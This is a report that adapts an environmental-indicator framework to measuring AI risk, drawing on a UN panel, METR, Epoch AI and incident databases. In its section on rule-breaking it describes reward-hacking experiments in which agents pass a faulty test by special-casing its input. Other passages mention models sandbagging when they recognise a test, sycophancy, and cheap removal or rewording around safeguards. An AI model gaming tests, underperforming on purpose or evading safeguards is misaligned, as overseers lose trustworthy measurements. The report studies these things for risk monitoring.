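People who talk about "the state of AI" usually mean what the best systems can do. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) uses "state" this way when it describes the 40-member panel's mandate as regular assessment of "the state, risks and capabilities of AI".

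An agency could build its categories on this usage and track the condition of AI itself. Investment would be a driver, research and computing would be pressures, capability would be the state, and harm to society would be the impact. One argument for treating capability as the state is that it accumulates, as nutrients do in a lake, whereas most pressures in environmental reports are flows. For example, once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model), nobody can recall them.

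If capability were classed as the state, no category would cover the condition of society. Two countries with access to the same models would be in the same state, even if only one had repaired its software. An official who spent money on better hospital backups would see no indicator improve until the next attack. The rest of this report therefore treats capability as a pressure and uses "state" only for the state of society.

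Capability and the tendency to misbehave are comparable to the toxicity of an emission. The damage from a release depends on the amount and on how toxic the substance is. For AI, the amount is the number of systems and how much people use them. Capability determines how much damage a system could do in a single incident, and the tendency to misbehave determines how often it does something harmful, such as ignoring an instruction. If agents carry out 10 million tasks a day and break an important instruction in one of every 100,000, that makes 100 violations a day. If a new model breaks instructions half as often but people give it four times as many tasks, violations rise to 200 a day, even though its developer can truthfully call it safer.

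The comparison is limited because a model's capabilities depend on the tools its users give it, whereas arsenic is equally toxic in every well. The United Nations panel concludes that evaluators must examine the deployed system, meaning the model together with its tools, environment and users. Without a description of that set-up, a capability figure is hard to interpret, as is an emission factor that omits the type of fuel.

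### Cases that fit more than one category

Some developers have a model that they consider too dangerous to release and use only themselves. Such a model counts as a pressure on society from the day the developer's staff start using it, because they are part of society and the model may write their code or run their experiments. This is true even though the model has gone through only development, and not diffusion, in the chain of Bernardi and colleagues. The state it acts on is the condition of the company, such as how well its staff can oversee the model and how secure its computers are.

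A model that sits unused on a server is not yet a pressure, but like a tank of chlorine, it could become one if it leaked or was stolen. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request. An agency should list unused models separately from those in public use. It may have to leave the line blank, because government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, according to the United Nations panel. Readers would at least see from the blank that the figures for public models are incomplete.

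The share of AI models that have a certain built-in safeguard, such as training to refuse dangerous requests, is a response indicator, and how the models behave with the safeguard in place is a pressure indicator. Environmental agencies make the same distinction for cars. They count the share of cars with catalytic converters as a response and the gases that leave the exhaust as a pressure. An agency monitoring AI can report both indicators, as long as it does not count the same improvement twice.

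Many AI users have a reason to remove a model's safeguards, unlike most drivers, who have little reason to remove a catalytic converter. Bernardi and colleagues note that a small team with access to a model's weights can remove the safeguards cheaply, and that users without the weights can get around many of them by rewording their requests. The United Nations panel judges that the developer of an open-weight model has almost no means of limiting misuse. The pressure from such a model therefore needs to be measured twice, once as the developer released it and once after testers have tried to remove the safeguards. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, the first measurement may be closer to the pressure the public faces, but the second shows the pressure that could result if someone stole the weights.

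When AI helps with AI research, a pressure strengthens the activity that produced it, creating a loop that the usual DPSIR diagram lacks. The United Nations panel reports that access to the most advanced models is becoming more important for building the next ones. The agency can keep these models under pressures, because moving them to drivers would remove them from the figures on what AI can do. It can then measure the loop at the link between drivers and pressures, where environmental reports use emission factors. A suitable measure would be the time or money developers need for a given gain in capability.

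The link matters because development can speed up even when a company's budget and staff stay the same. Suppose the company's first new model takes 12 months to develop, and each model shortens the work on the next by 20%. The following three then take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. The company finishes all four in about 35 months instead of 48, and an agency that watched only investment and hiring would miss the change.

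AI can also be used for defence. In April 2026, AI developers and large technology and financial companies began using advanced models to find weaknesses in widely used software, while the developers withheld the models from the general public. The United Nations panel reports that the makers of the Firefox browser made 423 security fixes that month, up from about 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The models' ability to find flaws is still a pressure, because attackers could use it too. The decision to give defenders access first is a response, and the number of flaws left in the browser is part of the state.

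Nobody knows that last number, so a jump in fixes could mean that the browser has become much safer, or that it contained far more flaws than anyone thought and still does. Fixes also protect only the people who install them, so the share of users with an up-to-date browser may be a better indicator of the state of society than the number of fixes. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that defenders gain if they can use the most advanced systems to fix flaws faster than others can exploit them with the weaker systems that are widely available. An agency could track this by comparing how long it takes to fix a flaw with how long it takes attackers to use it.

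### Where the comparison with pollution fails

AI models, unlike sulphur dioxide, sometimes behave differently when they are being measured. The United Nations panel describes evidence that they can sometimes recognise a test, and warns that they might then score lower on tests of dangerous capabilities, either because people instruct them to or without being told to. Ordinary measurement errors tend to fall on both sides of the true value, but this one would make the pressure look too low, and it would be most serious for the models that most need a reliable test. People also adapt to protective measures. When hospitals close one route into their networks, criminals look for another, so last year's estimate of the relation between attacks and damage may no longer hold.

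The harm from pollution has usually shown up in measurements that worsened gradually, as when Norway's lakes lost their fish over decades. The worst harm from AI might come in a single event. If the chance of a disaster were 10% each year, regardless of what happened before, the probability of five years without one would be 0.9^5, or 59%. An agency could therefore publish five annual reports with nothing under impacts even though the risk was large. Such a disaster would be more like a dam failure or an explosion at a chemical plant than like acid rain. Engineers assess a dam's safety by its cracks and water level rather than by its past failures.

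Power stations sold electricity, and sulphur dioxide was waste, so engineers could remove the gas without changing the product. With AI, the dangerous property is often the one that customers pay for. Bernardi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between use and misuse: restricting what a model knows about viruses might hinder a terrorist, but it would also hinder students and scientists who fight disease. Fertiliser is a closer comparison than sulphur dioxide, because the same nutrients that help feed people also harm lakes. The target for this kind of pressure should therefore not be zero. A fall in the pressure may also mean that users have lost something useful, so an agency that reports the fall should report that loss too.

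Finally, agencies would have no undisturbed society to compare with. Smeets and Weterings write that a count of black terns, a marsh bird, is more informative when compared with a count from a similar but less disturbed area. More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, and no one knows what the natural level of dependence on it would be. Countries that adopt AI slowly differ from the others in many other ways. The United Nations panel cites research that found a relative fall in employment among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect. The panel takes the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different results under different institutions. That is a good reason to measure the state of society, but it also means that neither country can serve as a baseline for the other. Agencies could instead compare new figures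 with their own earlier ones, if they start collecting them soon. How much dependence is acceptable would remain a political choice.

### A framework borrowed from ecology

The Chinese researchers Li, Qi and Fang take the ecological comparison further in *Construction of Safety Risk Assessment Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems*. They start from a scheme that ecologists use to assess risks, in which how much a stressor affects an ecosystem depends on exposure. They treat generative AI, mainly systems that produce text, as the stressor, and society together with its technology as the ecosystem.

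Li and colleagues' framework has three dimensions. The first, "algorithmic fidelity", is how far a system's output matches what people can reasonably expect. It covers how accurately the system reproduces existing knowledge, how well it reasons from that knowledge to something new, and whether its language is neutral, for example whether it describes men and women in equally active terms in letters of recommendation. The second, "technological dominance", combines how widely professionals and the public use AI, how much work they hand over to it, and how carefully they check the results. The third, "administrative governance capacity", covers the authorities' stated policies, powers, resources and rules, and the groups they involve.

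Li and colleagues illustrated this with AI that assists doctors in China. They proposed tests based on clinical guidelines and drug leaflets, and gave extra weight to factual accuracy and to whether users check the output. They judged that official use was still low, partly because regulators had no clear category for medical products with such open-ended output. But many doctors used general chatbots to write records, search the literature or even get ideas for a diagnosis, and nobody controlled the quality of this use or could easily track it. Li and colleagues rated the possible consequences as high, and both exposure and governance capacity as medium.

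All these ratings are qualitative. Li and colleagues call the exercise a theoretical exploration and leave later studies to check the ratings against data. They also acknowledge that they have not settled how far the ecological analogy holds, that their indicators have not been validated on a large scale, and that the weights are hard to set. The governance dimension may also not suit countries with other political systems.

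In DPSIR terms, fidelity describes the pressure. Technological dominance covers both use and dependence, so the number of users is part of the pressure and their habit of checking is part of the state. Governance capacity resembles a response, but in the analogy it is the ecosystem's ability to regulate itself, which is closer to the "response" of the original stress-response system. Unlike DPSIR, the framework has no heading for drivers. Its most useful lesson for an AI report is that official and informal use can differ. An agency that counted only approved medical products would report low exposure in a country where doctors consult chatbots at work.

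### The people who build the systems

A report that treats AI as a pollutant or a stressor can make it look like an outside force. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, accuses the United Nations panel of this mistake and traces it through successive definitions of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 restored "designed to operate" but not "human-defined". The panel's definition describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither design nor objectives.

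Salvaggio calls the result "the system from nowhere". He objects, for instance, to the panel's statement that chatbots have developed sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. He says companies strengthened this habit by training the chatbots on human ratings, and executives released them anyway because their business depends on keeping users engaged. Policymakers who read only about what AI does will overlook the decisions they could change, such as what a company rewards in training. He recommends following the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports repeatedly attribute global warming to human activity.

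The panel's report discusses the human decisions that shape AI's effects, but a reader who adopts only its definition will miss them. Salvaggio himself quotes the panel's statement that "the primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions". The panel also writes that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and that they produced 91% of notable models in 2025. Another article in Tech Policy Press, which questions the panel's independence, credits it with recognising that the outcomes of AI depend on human and institutional choices.

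A driver category would help because an agency would have to ask why anyone builds these systems to complete its report. Profit counts as a driver in DPSIR, so the category would also address a related complaint by the Manushya Foundation, which argues that the panel describes the harm from companion chatbots but leaves out its cause, the profit that companies make from lonely users.

Salvaggio's own objection is more fundamental. Words like "competition" and "investment" can hide the people who make decisions just as well as "AI" does. In a press release from the United Nations (2026), the panel's co-chair Maria Ressa speaks of "the forces driving AI forward" without identifying who is responsible for them. The decisions that Salvaggio wants made visible fall between the drivers and the pressures, in the category that the revised scheme DAPSI(W)R(M) calls activities. For example, competition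 leads to a chatbot that flatters its users only when a company chooses a way of training that rewards flattery.

An agency could keep those decisions visible by breaking down its pressure figures by company, as environmental agencies break down emissions by sector and the blame matrices for acid rain did by country. It could then set targets. According to a European Environment Agency template for indicator fact sheets, hosted by the Italian environmental institute ISPRA, performance indicators are especially relevant where specific groups can be held accountable, and they mostly concern drivers and pressures.

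This would also settle part of the dispute over language. Salvaggio insists that developers engineered the behaviour that the panel describes as deception. But training can produce tendencies that no developer intended or foresaw, and a report has to record them as properties of the system. Recording them this way does not excuse the developer. Similarly, chemists describe sulphur dioxide without mentioning the power station's owner, but the owner is still responsible for the emissions, even though the harm to fish was unintended.

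Responsibility is harder to divide when one company publishes a model's weights, another modifies the model and a third sells it to hospitals. The agency would have to record who made which change, and for now it would depend on those companies for most of the information.

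## Measuring the drivers and pressures of AI risk

AI companies publish little about how much computing power they use, what their unreleased models can do or how often their agents violate instructions. Most figures on the drivers and pressures of AI risk are therefore outsiders' estimates. Many of these estimates are more reliable for growth than for absolute levels, so an agency should give separate error ranges for the two.

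### Investment and revenue

Customers pay AI developers such as Anthropic, developers pay cloud companies for computing, and cloud companies pay chipmakers. An agency that added up the revenue of all three would count some of the same dollars three times, so it has to choose one point in this chain at which to measure revenue and keep using it.

One possible place to measure is developers' spending on computing. *Data Insights*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, put Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Another is the capital spending of the cloud companies. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash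 from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to use savings or raise outside money, which would make this driver more sensitive to investor sentiment. However, capital spending also includes things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

Revenue is a rough measure of demand, and it can mislead when companies account for similar sales differently. In September 2026, many news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (sales from a recent period projected over a whole year) was $70 billion. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gave the figure as $50 billion and attributed the difference to accounting. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company, which keeps $20. Anthropic would record $100 in revenue and list the $20 as an expense, while OpenAI, for certain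 partner sales, would record only its own $80. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales using Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies.

A report on AI risk could use either method. The gross figure is closer to what customers pay, and so to demand, while the net figure is closer to what the company can spend on its next model. An agency that switched from a gross figure of $70 billion in one edition to a net figure of $50 billion in the next would report a 29% fall when only the method had changed.

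### Chips

Chip sales are a physical measure of investment in AI, and they limit how much AI anyone can train or run. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At the more recent rate, capacity sold doubles about every nine months. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before the next generation of chips from Nvidia, the largest manufacturer.

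Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates such figures from company accounts, prices, analysts' estimates and media reports, because chip companies don't consistently disclose how many chips they sell. To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts each one into "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip, by dividing its maximum number of 8-bit operations per second by that of the H100. A recent Google chip can do about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion relies on chip specifications, and real performance can differ. The count also includes delivered chips that data centres may not have switched on yet.

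Most of the 90% ranges run from about a third below the central estimate to half above it. The quality of the estimates varies by manufacturer. For example, Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, an earlier data set, estimated that Nvidia sold about 551,000 H100 chips in the first quarter of 2024, with a range of 467,000 to 647,000. For one Huawei chip, the estimate was 12,500 and the range 6,250 to 25,000, with a note not to take that range too literally. Some of the Amazon estimates had no range.

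A constant percentage error does not affect the estimated growth rate. If the analysts missed a third of all chips every quarter, sales would still appear to grow 2.5 times a year. The estimated rate would be wrong only if the percentage error changed, for instance because manufacturers with poor data gained market share. When a company's financial period doesn't match the calendar quarter, the analysts spread its sales evenly over the period, which can make a sudden rise or fall look gradual.

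### How much AI is running

Chips put pressure on society only when they are used, and the quantity of AI in use depends on what people run on them and how efficiently. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that agentic inference capacity, meaning the capacity to run AI agents, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. The ratio suggests that each unit of computing could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, an increase that an agency tracking only chips would have missed.

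Measures of computing capacity do not show how that capacity is used. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that much of the world's AI computing lies outside the leading developers. It probably goes to smaller language-model companies, users of open-weight models, and systems for images, biology, robotics or recommendations. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how five large developers divide their computing between research, training and inference (running finished models), but inference includes ordinary chatbot conversations as well as agents.

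An agency could put these pieces together in a formula modelled on the Kaya identity:

AI activity = computing capacity × share used for agents × tasks per unit of computing

The growth in the first and third rows of the following table resembles Epoch AI's estimates, but all the levels and the whole second row are invented for illustration.

| Factor | First year | Second year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
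| Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | 10 million | 25 million | 2.5 |
| Share used for agents | 10% | 20% | 2.0 |
| Tasks per H100-equivalent per day | 50 | 90 | 1.8 |
| Agent tasks per day | 50 million | 450 million | 9.0 |

Activity in this example grows ninefold, although capacity grows only 2.5 times. Like the Kaya identity, the formula doesn't explain why anything changed.

The result is also less certain than any single factor. Suppose the capacity estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and the other two factors by a factor of 2. If all three errors were in the same direction, the result could be wrong by a factor of 6. If the errors were independent, a factor of about 3 would be more typical, which puts activity in the second year between roughly 150 million and 1.3 billion tasks a day.

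The share used for agents is probably the least reliable number, and it can change quickly. Epoch AI found that the use of coding agents by OpenAI's own researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Those researchers are not typical users, but their use matters for the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

Tasks are also less uniform than tonnes of sulphur dioxide. An agent that corrects a spelling mistake and one that rewrites a large program have each completed one task. If people start giving agents longer jobs, the number of tasks per unit of computing may fall while the amount of work rises. An agency could reduce this problem by weighting each task by the time a skilled person would need to do it. The best-known measure of capability is also based on this time.

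### What the systems can do

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, measures capability as a time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. The method has four steps:

1. People with relevant skills attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software. METR records how long the successful attempts took and estimates a time for tasks that nobody completed.
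2. The AI model attempts the same tasks.
3. Analysts fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.
4. They read off the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written like this, where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

For a hypothetical model with a horizon of 8 hours and b equal to 1, the chance of success is 80% for a 2-hour task, 50% for an 8-hour task and 20% for a 32-hour task. These lengths are the time a person needs, and the model may finish much faster, so an 8-hour horizon does not mean that it works unaided for 8 hours. The model also fails at half of 8-hour tasks, so the horizon does not mean that anyone could safely leave such tasks to it.

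*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November report for METR, found that AI models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold in a year. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. This growth is much faster than the longer trend in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which in January calculated a doubling time of 196 days (about 6.4 months) for the whole period since GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

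The full title of the November report adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is a shortage of long tasks. Most tasks behind the original figures took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally because the task set contained few very long tasks, and METR had guessed the human times for these more often than it had measured them.

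Longer tasks are expensive to prepare. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks.

The human times are uncertain too, but errors in them affect the trend less than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an agency's estimate of when models would pass a certain horizon could therefore be wrong by a little over four months, even if the trend were exactly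 right. The reanalysis could not rule out one error that would affect the trend. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they should, because those people finished faster.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the usual assumption that equal proportional increases require equal improvement holds fairly well. The best models passed 30 minutes some time ago, so the finding casts more doubt on comparisons with early growth than on the recent trend.

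It also supports part of a more general complaint in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, which argues that test scores can show which of two models is better, but not how much better. Human time is at least a unit that readers understand, but doubling the horizon need not double the danger. If an attack on a hospital takes a skilled person 20 hours, a rise in the horizon from 2 hours to 4 may matter little to the hospital, while a rise from 15 to 30 could matter a great deal.

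The trend also does not describe every ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically, which makes models easier to train. METR's November tests also included work that requires judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A report on risk should therefore present the time horizon as a measure of software work and report other dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, separately.

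### How often agents break the rules

Capability tests show what a system can do when it tries. Measuring its tendency to misbehave requires a situation in which it could misbehave but might not. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) created such a situation with faulty programming tests. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, fixing the design and analysis of each in advance.

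Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test was faulty, so only code that returned a wrong answer could pass it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Honesty meant either handing in a correct solution, even though the faulty test would reject it, or pointing out the mistake in the test. A cheating agent wrote code that, for example, recognised the test's input and returned the wrong answer needed to pass. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

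In some experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, with each piece labeled as accepted or rejected. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model Vaid used most. These results come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with an empty record | 6% |
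| Alone, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Teammate's cheat in the record, marked as accepted | 94% |
| Same kind of record, plus a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| Cheat in the record, after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all such cheats | 34% |

A developer could truthfully have published the 7% figure, while a customer running teams of agents could have seen 94%. A single sentence about how the system accepts code raised the rate from 6% to 44%. Describing the set-up is therefore even more important for a tendency figure than for a capability figure.

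Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent could see the code of six neighbours, without labels. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Multiplying the number of tasks by a fixed rate may therefore give the wrong number of violations. For example, at those percentages, the overall rate would be about 6% if a tenth of all agents had a cheating neighbour and 23% if half did, with the same model and instructions. More agents working together can thus raise the rate as well as the number of tasks, much as extra nitrogen does more harm in a lake that also contains phosphorus.

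The size of the effect depends on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat, and no agent cheated on a second problem in the network experiment. Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so ranking companies from one experiment could be unfair. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the percentages are poor estimates of how often agents cheat at work. They are better evidence that an agency should test the same model both alone and in a team, with the same wording every year.

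### Tests that stop working

A test loses its value as an indicator when all the best models get nearly the same score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) saturated when the leading models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. Their index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the statistical noise in that gap:

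R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index approaches 1 as the gap disappears. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root. For a hypothetical test with 400 questions, this gives 20. If the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%, the standard error is 9.5 percentage points, R is 0.42 and the index is 0.84, which they classify as high. With 10,000 questions and the same scores, the index would be 0.41, or moderate.

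Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that 29 had high or very high saturation. This count depends heavily on the settings of their saturation formula. When they changed its adjustment for the number of questions, fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, although their ranking changed little. Benchmark age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation, but the benefit of size is partly built into the formula. Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence against secrecy.

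A test can saturate because models have mastered the task. A saturated test of a dangerous ability still shows that models can do at least what it tests, but scores that level off at the top of the scale do not show that progress has stopped. An agency should introduce a harder test before the old one saturates and run both on the same models for a while, so that it can join the two series. METR compared its old and new task sets in this way for models from 2023 onwards.

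Public measurements also miss models that outsiders cannot test. *METR's Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers public models, but not all of them, because METR has limited capacity. The published trend is therefore a lower bound on the time horizons of existing models. If a developer kept its best model private for six months and progress followed the November trend, that model's horizon would be about three times the best public model's.

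Evaluators with special access to a company may learn more than they can publish. Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up its own research in October 2026. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed information could help other developers move faster. An agency that used such conclusions would need to tell readers that they cannot check them, unless the agency had a legal right to the data.

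The problem is smaller for models with published weights because anyone can test them. In October 2026, the best of these models was six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's measure of cyber capabilities. An agency could report this delay as a separate indicator, since it suggests how long defenders have before attackers can run a similar model without the developer's supervision.

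Models can sometimes tell a test from real use, but evaluators can look for signs of this. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning and judged that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR also found many cases of cheating in the same review. It asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about whether the results could be misleading, and the answers made METR more confident. An agency could print the outcome of such checks beside each score, along with how much of the evidence came from the developer.

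## Measuring the state of society and the harm done by AI

State is probably the least measured of the five categories, because no one has the access to a whole society that companies and outside evaluators have to the AI models they test. Health ministries, cyber agencies and statistical offices may know how quickly hospitals install software updates or how many paramedics can treat a chemical injury, but they mostly collect such facts for reasons unrelated to AI. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon et al., 2025) cites a 2023 review that described a "context gap" in which evaluators concentrated on the technical parts of AI systems and rarely studied the society around them.

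### A framework for measuring resilience

Gandhi and colleagues try to narrow the gap with methods from research on disasters and critical infrastructure. Analysts first define what would make a society resilient to a given risk, then choose measurable indicators for each part of the definition. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as poor public health. Coping capacity covers resources for absorbing a shock and recovering from it immediately. Adaptive capacity covers policies and other measures that reduce the risk over the medium and long term.

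In an attack with a nerve agent, for example, a shortage of hospital beds would be a vulnerability. Stocks of antidote and trained paramedics would be coping capacity, and rules that require chemical suppliers to check their customers would be adaptive capacity. Vulnerability and coping capacity overlap, because beds and paramedics both help treat the injured. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if society made no meaningful response. They decided that this definition would be more precise but too hard to put into practice.

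The table condenses their indicators for the two risks they chose as illustrations.

| Category | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Share of people who use the internet or bank online; number and severity of attacks | Hospital beds per person; infant mortality; crowded events; extremist groups; availability of weapons materials and expertise |
| Coping capacity | Incident response teams; number of security professionals; how widely users install software fixes | Emergency plans; disease surveillance; stocks of medicines; trained first responders |
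| Adaptive capacity | Training of future security staff; security standards for critical infrastructure; AI tools for defence | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; long-term emergency planning; preparedness of citizens; AI tools for detecting outbreaks |

Some vulnerability indicators apply to both risks, including national income, tax revenue as a share of GDP, and measures of democracy and peace.

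An agency could use only some of the table's entries in the state category of a DPSIR report. Hospital beds, medicine stocks and installed software fixes belong there. The number of cyberattacks is a pressure because it depends on the attackers. A law on DNA screening is a response, but the share of DNA orders that suppliers screen is part of the state.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, a country whose AI policy they knew and where they expected to find public data. They found that 30.5% of businesses with ten or more employees had experienced cyberattacks, compared with an OECD average of 19.5%. In 2024, only 15% of government bodies met the required cybersecurity practices. Australia did not require suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and only two of six hospitals in a Queensland survey had held chemical or biological training in the past year. Gandhi and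 colleagues gave no overall score but concluded that Australia might have room to improve its medical stockpiles, DNA screening, preparedness training, government cybersecurity and cyber workforce.

Their main difficulty was the lack of a baseline. They had neither defined an adequate level of resilience nor collected the same data for other countries, so they could not tell whether Australia's figures were good enough. Many of their sources were rankings, which show only how a country compares with others. The Global Health Security Index, for example, placed Australia second in the world for oversight of dangerous biological research with a score of just 50%. The International Telecommunication Union put the country in its top tier for cybersecurity, although only 15% of government bodies met the required practices.

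Indicators of the same thing also conflicted. The health index ranked the capacity of Australia's health system fifth in the world, but the country had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 4.6. That comparison is rough because the two bed figures come from different organisations and years. The health index dates from 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. For cybersecurity, Gandhi and colleagues found no index with usable detail. They used the number of Australian software developers on GitHub, 1.8 million, as a stand-in for the number of security professionals, although most developers do other work. Internet use, at 97.1%, was already too high to show a further increase in dependence on digital services.

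An agency could rely less on rankings if it set absolute standards, like the critical loads used for acid rain. For example, it might run exercises to test whether hospitals can work safely for three days without electronic records, and report the share that can. Someone would still have to justify the three-day threshold.

Gandhi and colleagues also suggest that AI developers could use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs in a given country. This suits some risks better than others. A developer that relaxed its safeguards in a country with strong cyber defences would also help criminals there attack hospitals in countries with weak ones.

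The framework leaves out loss of control. Gandhi and colleagues considered including it but found that the definitions needed to assess a society's capacity were still underdeveloped. They point to early work on human oversight, on companies' internal use of their own models, and on emergency plans. Until such work yields usable indicators, the state category will have the fewest for one of the risks that most concern people who study advanced AI.

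An agency could start by studying failures of ordinary technology. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines, police and media, with losses of more than A$1 billion. The outage was not caused by AI, but it showed how badly these organisations coped without systems they relied on. The agency could record how long each one took to restore its services by hand, and later compare these times with recovery times after interruptions to AI services.

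### How databases collect cases of harm

Databases of AI incidents are the obvious sources of data on impacts. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) classifies events that caused harm, by severity, as incidents, serious incidents or disasters. Events that could have caused harm are hazards or serious hazards.

The AI Incident Database, a project of the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, records harms and near harms from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a report, and editors also search for cases. Its incident numbers had reached at least 1828 by mid-November 2026. Each incident gets one number regardless of size, so a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly cost more than 20,000 people at least $28 million counts the same as a Japanese self-driving bus hitting a stone wall without injuring anyone.

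According to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), the database added 108 incidents in the three months to January 2026. It added 148 between May and July, but this 37% increase is not a reliable measure of the change in harm. Atherton, who edits the database, warns in the later roundup that clusters of cases partly reflect what the editors chose to research. For example, reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo led him to search for earlier cases there, which gave the country many new entries. Only about a third of the first 122 incidents listed for May to July are dated to those months, and one is from 2020. An agency should therefore count incidents by the date they happened and expect the figures for recent months to rise as editors add cases they missed.

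The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is automated and listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the cases come from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. An earlier version of the OECD page, whose newest entry was from 29 September, listed about 17,991, so the total grew by more than 900 in roughly six weeks. The OECD used a different method before November 2024, which makes comparisons across that date unreliable.

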